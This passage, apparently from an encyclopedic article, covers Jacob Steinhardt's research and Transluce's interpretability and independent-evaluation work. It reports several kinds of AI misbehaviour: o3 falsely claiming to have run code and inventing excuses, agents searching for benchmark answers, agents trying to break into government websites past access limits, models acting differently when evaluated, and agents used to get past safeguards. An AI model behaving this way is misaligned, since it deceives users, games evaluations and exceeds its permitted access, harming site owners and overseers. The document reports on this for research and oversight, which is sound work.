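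*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Steinhardt's definition of emergence doesn't require suddenness, so his broader claim holds even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right. Their argument does more to weaken his warning about forecasting, because steady progress on an underlying measure would give researchers something to extrapolate, though they would still have to know in advance which measure to watch.

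### Forecasting world events with language models

The group also tried to get language models to predict future events. In 2022 Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others released Autocast, a set of forecasting questions on which models did far worse than people. Steinhardt pointed out that models had been just as far behind on MATH a year earlier.

Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang, Chen Yueh-Han and Steinhardt built a much stronger system two years later, described in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). Given a question such as whether a bill will pass by a certain date, the system searches for relevant news, uses language models to reason about what it finds, and combines several of their forecasts into one. The researchers also fine-tuned a model for the task by training it further on suitable examples. They tested the system on questions that appeared after the models' training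 data ended, so the data couldn't have contained the answers.

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score in the paper is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The system averaged 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd, meaning the combined forecast of people on the forecasting platforms. The best model without the added search and training scored 0.208, so the system closed about half of the gap between that model and the crowd. The outcome the system rated more likely happened 71.5% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the crowd.

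The system nearly matched the crowd on sports but was far behind on the environment and energy. It beat the crowd when the researchers limited it to questions that suited its known strengths. This is a weaker result than beating the crowd overall, but it could still help someone who combines the system's forecasts with the crowd's.

Models have since likely caught up with superforecasters on at least one major test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The institute runs that benchmark to compare the two. Combining forecasts remains standard practice, and 86% of the winning bots in a fall 2025 tournament did so, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

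### Finding out what a model represents

Interpretability research explains a model's behavior from its internal computations. One aim is to find out whether a model represents a statement as true, regardless of its output. Researchers could train a detector on statements they have labeled true or false, but that requires them to know the answers. Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Steinhardt looked for a method that needs no labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023.

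Their method, contrast-consistent search, first turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. The researchers run a language model on both and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They adjust these numbers to remove the difference caused by one text containing "yes" and the other "no". A small program called a probe then converts each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true.

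The researchers train the probe to meet two conditions. The two probabilities, p⁺ for yes and p⁻ for no, should add up to 1, because exactly one of the statements is true. They also shouldn't both be 0.5, which would add up to 1 without deciding anything. The quantity to minimize is therefore

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

averaged over all the questions. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. The correct answers appear nowhere in the formula.

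Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. But a probe that labels every true statement false, and vice versa, can score equally well on the formula, so someone still has to determine which label means "true".

A more serious problem is that other properties can meet both conditions. If a text quotes someone's opinion, for example, exactly one of the two answers agrees with that person, and the probe might find agreement instead of truth. The method relies on the assumption that truth is the most prominent difference left after the adjustment for "yes" and "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites experiments in which that assumption failed.

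Researchers can use a probe of this kind to answer only the question they built it for. Pan, Lijie Chen and Steinhardt wanted to ask questions in ordinary language about a model's activations, a task they called LatentQA. Their paper came out in December 2024 and, according to ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning papers, appeared at ICLR 2026.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes the method. A language model writes prompts that set up a goal or persona, such as an instruction to answer like a pirate, along with questions and answers about them, such as "How will the model speak?" and "Like a pirate." The researchers give the prompts to a different model, the one they want to study, and record its activations. They then fine-tune another model, the decoder, to answer the questions from those activations. Some earlier methods also fed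 activations into a language model, but without training it to read them.

According to the survey, the decoder may not work well on cases unlike its training examples. This matters for safety because the training answers describe goals that somebody wrote into a prompt, and a decoder could learn to report those accurately but still miss a goal that a model acquired during its own training. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which builds directly on LatentQA, adds that researchers had used such decoders only for narrow purposes and tested them on similar tasks. Its remedy was to train decoders on more varied examples and test them on very different ones.

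Schmidt Sciences had already funded Steinhardt to work on the same general idea through a 2023 Early Career Fellowship in its AI2050 program. The project aims to build AI systems that discover and explain important facts about how other AI systems behave and might fail, and to provide ways of checking those explanations without trusting the systems that produce them. A LatentQA decoder doesn't meet the second aim by itself, because it is also a language model and its answers can be wrong.

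## Transluce and independent evaluation of AI, 2024–2026

Steinhardt founded Transluce with Sarah Schwettmann, an interpretability researcher from MIT who is now its chief scientist, and they announced it on October 23, 2024. Like his AI2050 project, it aims to use AI to explain AI, but on a larger scale and outside the university.

Transluce's founding letter set two requirements for tools that examine AI models. The tools had to scale, because models had become too large for researchers to keep doing much of this work by hand. AI agents would have to do most of it. The tools also had to be open to public checking, because a company that sells a model has a commercial interest in finding it safe. Steinhardt and Schwettmann, who wrote the letter, planned to publish their tools and try them in public on models that anyone can download, then work with AI companies and governments to bring internal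 testing up to the same standard.

### Describing every neuron in a model

One of the launch tools came with a database describing all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how the database was made. Steinhardt is the fifth of its six authors. A neuron is a unit that produces a number, its activation, at every word or word fragment the model reads. Its description is a guess about which text makes that number large.

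Choi and colleagues ran Llama on a large collection of chats and web pages and kept the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. They gave 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most activating words highlighted, to a second language model and had it propose a description of the neuron. They repeated this 25 times per neuron with different excerpts to get varied descriptions.

A third model, the simulator, then tested each description by using it to predict the neuron's activation at each word of some new text, on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The test used 20 excerpts that activated the neuron strongly and 5 random ones. The random excerpts penalize descriptions so broad that they fit almost any text.

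One neuron in the last layer responded to excerpts in English, Russian and Italian that had no obvious subject in common. A guess about technical information or official documents scored 0.01, and a guess about certain capital letters scored 0.28. The highest-scoring guess, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert, who was one of the authors. The comparison favored the automatic method, which had 25 attempts per neuron while the expert averaged three. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions. With a simulator that lacked this training, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* had reported that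 even GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people.

The clearest gain was in cost. Describing every neuron in the model cost about $21,000, or less than five cents each. The expert, who took 3.6 minutes per description, would have needed about 27,500 hours to describe each neuron once. But the scores mostly cover the text that activates a neuron most strongly, and the descriptions don't explain how the model uses a neuron to reach its answer.

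The Monitor interface, released the same day, lets people search these descriptions and turn down groups of neurons. One reader of the founding letter asked Llama how many r's are in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed active neurons related to Indian currency, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed them, Llama correctly answered two.

The other launch tool was a set of investigator agents, AI models trained to search for inputs that bring out a specified behavior in another model. Transluce's *Research* lists later work that used such agents to get past the safeguards of leading models (September 2025) and extended activation oracles, the successors to Steinhardt's LatentQA decoders, to models with a trillion parameters (August 2026).

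### False reports from o3

On April 16, 2025, Transluce published its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model that had no tool for running code. Human testers and investigator agents held more than 1,000 conversations with the model, which often falsely claimed to have run code. In 71 conversations, it claimed to have used its own laptop outside ChatGPT.

When users challenged such statements, o3 often added more false details. In one conversation, it gave a number that it claimed to have tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake.

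Transluce suggested two causes for the false reports. Training that rewards only correct final answers does little to encourage a model to admit that it can't do something. o3 also had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns when a user asked how it had reached an answer. Transluce could not test either explanation properly without access to OpenAI's training. The false reports don't prove an intent to deceive. A model trained on human writing may simply produce what a person would write, and a person asked the same question might truthfully mention running code on a laptop.

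The team used Docent, its tool for analyzing transcripts of AI agents, to find patterns in the conversations. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes another use of the tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Transluce reran the benchmark and used Docent to compare one model's failures with the other's successes on the same tasks. In under an hour, Transluce found a likely cause. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of attempts, compared with 29% for the older one, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher.

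The Princeton-led Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents across several benchmarks, also used Docent to check agents' logs. It found that some agents had searched online for the benchmark itself instead of solving the task.

### The mental health evaluation

In August 2026 Transluce published a much larger study of how chatbots respond to people experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It covered 77 model variants from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce wrote profiles of 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and generated more than 50,000 conversations between them and the models. Using simulated users avoids involving real people in crisis and lets researchers test every model with the same users.

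Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviors, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory. To make the simulated users realistic, Transluce used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude.

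Newer models did far better than older ones and almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Part of that gap is uncertain because Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, and the chatbot apps in which most people used them may have had extra safeguards.

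The remaining problems mostly arose when a user presented the situation as a task, such as creative writing or a farewell note. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Schwettmann said in Axios' *Study* (2026).

Transluce also compared current chatbot apps with the developer versions of the same models, using access granted by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The apps were not generally safer, apart from banners listing places to get help.

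In October 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) described a study in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Transluce had found, more reassuringly, that newer models connect users with human support more often than older ones did. Both findings can be true, since referrals may have become more common and still be too rare.

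### AI agents on government websites

In September 2026 Steinhardt co-wrote two reports about rogue AI agents on the public internet. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of a web security service that agents had used to get around limits on their internet access. Steinhardt is listed last of its nine authors, who came from Transluce, MIT and two companies. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) came a week later and added records from a Portuguese web archive. It lists Steinhardt and Conrad Stosz, also of Transluce, as senior authors.

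The agents were apparently looking up ordinary facts, such as school statistics and old divorce records. When normal methods failed, some of them tried to break into the sites that held the data. The reports describe five such targets, and the evidence connecting them to OpenAI varies:

| Target | Dates in 2026 | Connection to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | May 25–26 | None established |
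| Data USA, a public statistics site | May 28 | Linked to a group of agents that OpenAI confirmed was its own |
| Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | Similar methods, but no confident attribution |
| US Department of Education | June 17 | More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai" |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June 20–21 | Linked to the same confirmed group |

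The attempts were crude, and Cable and colleagues found no evidence that any of the first three they examined had succeeded. They warned that the public records were too incomplete to rule out success. On the day the first report appeared, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. In the second report's data, Cable and colleagues found no case of agents obtaining non-public information. The US Department of Education said it had seen no effect on its services.

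The records show similar activity from March 6, 2026, about two months before the earliest incidents previously reported, and weaker evidence of it from November 2025. The methods grew more aggressive over that period. Cable and colleagues thought this was consistent with agents having learned the behavior over one or more training runs, but said the evidence did not prove it.

In October, volunteers working with Transluce reported similar behavior in models from developers other than OpenAI. They said agents running on MiniMax models, GLM models and Grok 4.5 had tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark tests. The volunteers could not establish that any of the attempts had worked.

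### Measurement as a route to regulation

Steinhardt had explained the reasoning behind this kind of work in a February 2026 essay, "Building Technology to Drive AI Governance". He argued that technology often drives regulation by making a problem measurable or by making good behavior cheap. Infrared imaging made large methane leaks from oil and gas companies visible from space, and the European Union then required satellite-verified standards for fossil fuel imports. Cheap pasteurization made safe milk the normal product, and mandatory standards followed.

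He saw the same openings in AI. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call for developers to evaluate their models, but without reproducible tests, each developer largely decides how to do so. Public scores for flattery, deception or the reinforcement of delusions would give companies a reason to compete on them, as carmakers do on fuel efficiency.

Careful evaluation is slow. METR often spends person-months on a single set of tests, and Docent is meant to reduce that kind of labor. Steinhardt also wanted technical ways for auditors to examine a model without being able to copy it, so that companies would have less reason to refuse. He concluded that people with strong technical skills could do more good by building such tools than by doing either technical research that ignores governance or policy work without technical solutions.

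His own examples also show that measurement can take a long time to change anything. He called the Keeling curve, a record of carbon dioxide in the air that began in 1958, a foundation of climate policy, but emissions kept rising for decades afterward. Steinhardt answers that governments and voters already want to regulate AI but lack the means to do it well. Better measurements will mostly document the problem if he is wrong about what they want.

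The analogy with methane is also imperfect because a developer can train a model to do well on a public test, whereas a gas leak doesn't change when a satellite passes over. Models' awareness of being evaluated can affect their behavior too, as it did in joint work with OpenAI that Apollo Research cites in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

When Transluce launched, a reader predicted that people would game any metric the lab made public. The reader pointed out that a lab offering private tests would at least know how many times a company had tried them. But private tests conflict with the founders' requirement of openness. Transluce released the simulated users and scoring rules from its mental health study, which lets other researchers check the results but also lets developers train on the same material.

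One partial remedy is to let outside evaluators see what models do during training and everyday use inside the company, where there is no public test to prepare for. This depends on the company's cooperation and rules that keep the evaluators independent.

### The AI Evaluator Forum

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that sets rules for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the forum published its AEF-1 standard, a checklist of minimum conditions for these evaluations, on December 4, 2025. For instance, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce used the standard to disclose the conditions of its mental health study and published a template of the agreements it had signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

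On September 18, 2026, the forum released an open letter calling on all frontier AI companies to embed independent evaluators. More than 200 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations signed it. Six days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar promise.

### Funding and independence

Transluce has financial ties to people at the companies it evaluates. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers that year, and as of November 3, 2026, it had carried out no paid evaluations.

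The policy bars any funder from controlling what Transluce publishes or which subjects it studies. It allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses the payment. Transluce may not hold shares in AI developers. No one who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it may evaluate its systems. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it must disclose funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees.

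These rules deal better with individual conflicts than with the lab's dependence on its donors. The policy does not limit the share of revenue that may come from one company's employees. It counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so the 38% excludes any gifts from people who had already left. Past employment doesn't by itself require recusal, so Steinhardt's earlier work at OpenAI would not exclude him from evaluating its models.

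### Inside OpenAI

On November 13, 2026, Transluce announced a six-week embedded assessment at OpenAI. Its staff will work inside the company under agreed terms and examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Three days later, OpenAI announced the wider program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The program also includes Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire.

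Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, at least one of which OpenAI has kept for internal use, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also review selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff members beforehand. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace.

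Transluce controls the text of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the removals meaningfully affect the conclusions, Transluce may say so. Transluce also may not publish any results about internal-only models, even if the most worrying behavior appears in them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version and can hear disputes over access or redactions.

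Critics objected that the program as a whole falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

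Transluce itself describes the access as "not comparable to 'employee-level'" access in its announcement, and calls the pilot a first step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, similarly judged that the program's assessors are credible and their work is welcome, but that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Transluce's pilot is smaller than Apollo Research's, for which six people will spend four months at OpenAI.

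Transluce's findings are not due until after mid-January 2027, six weeks from early December. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment early in 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.
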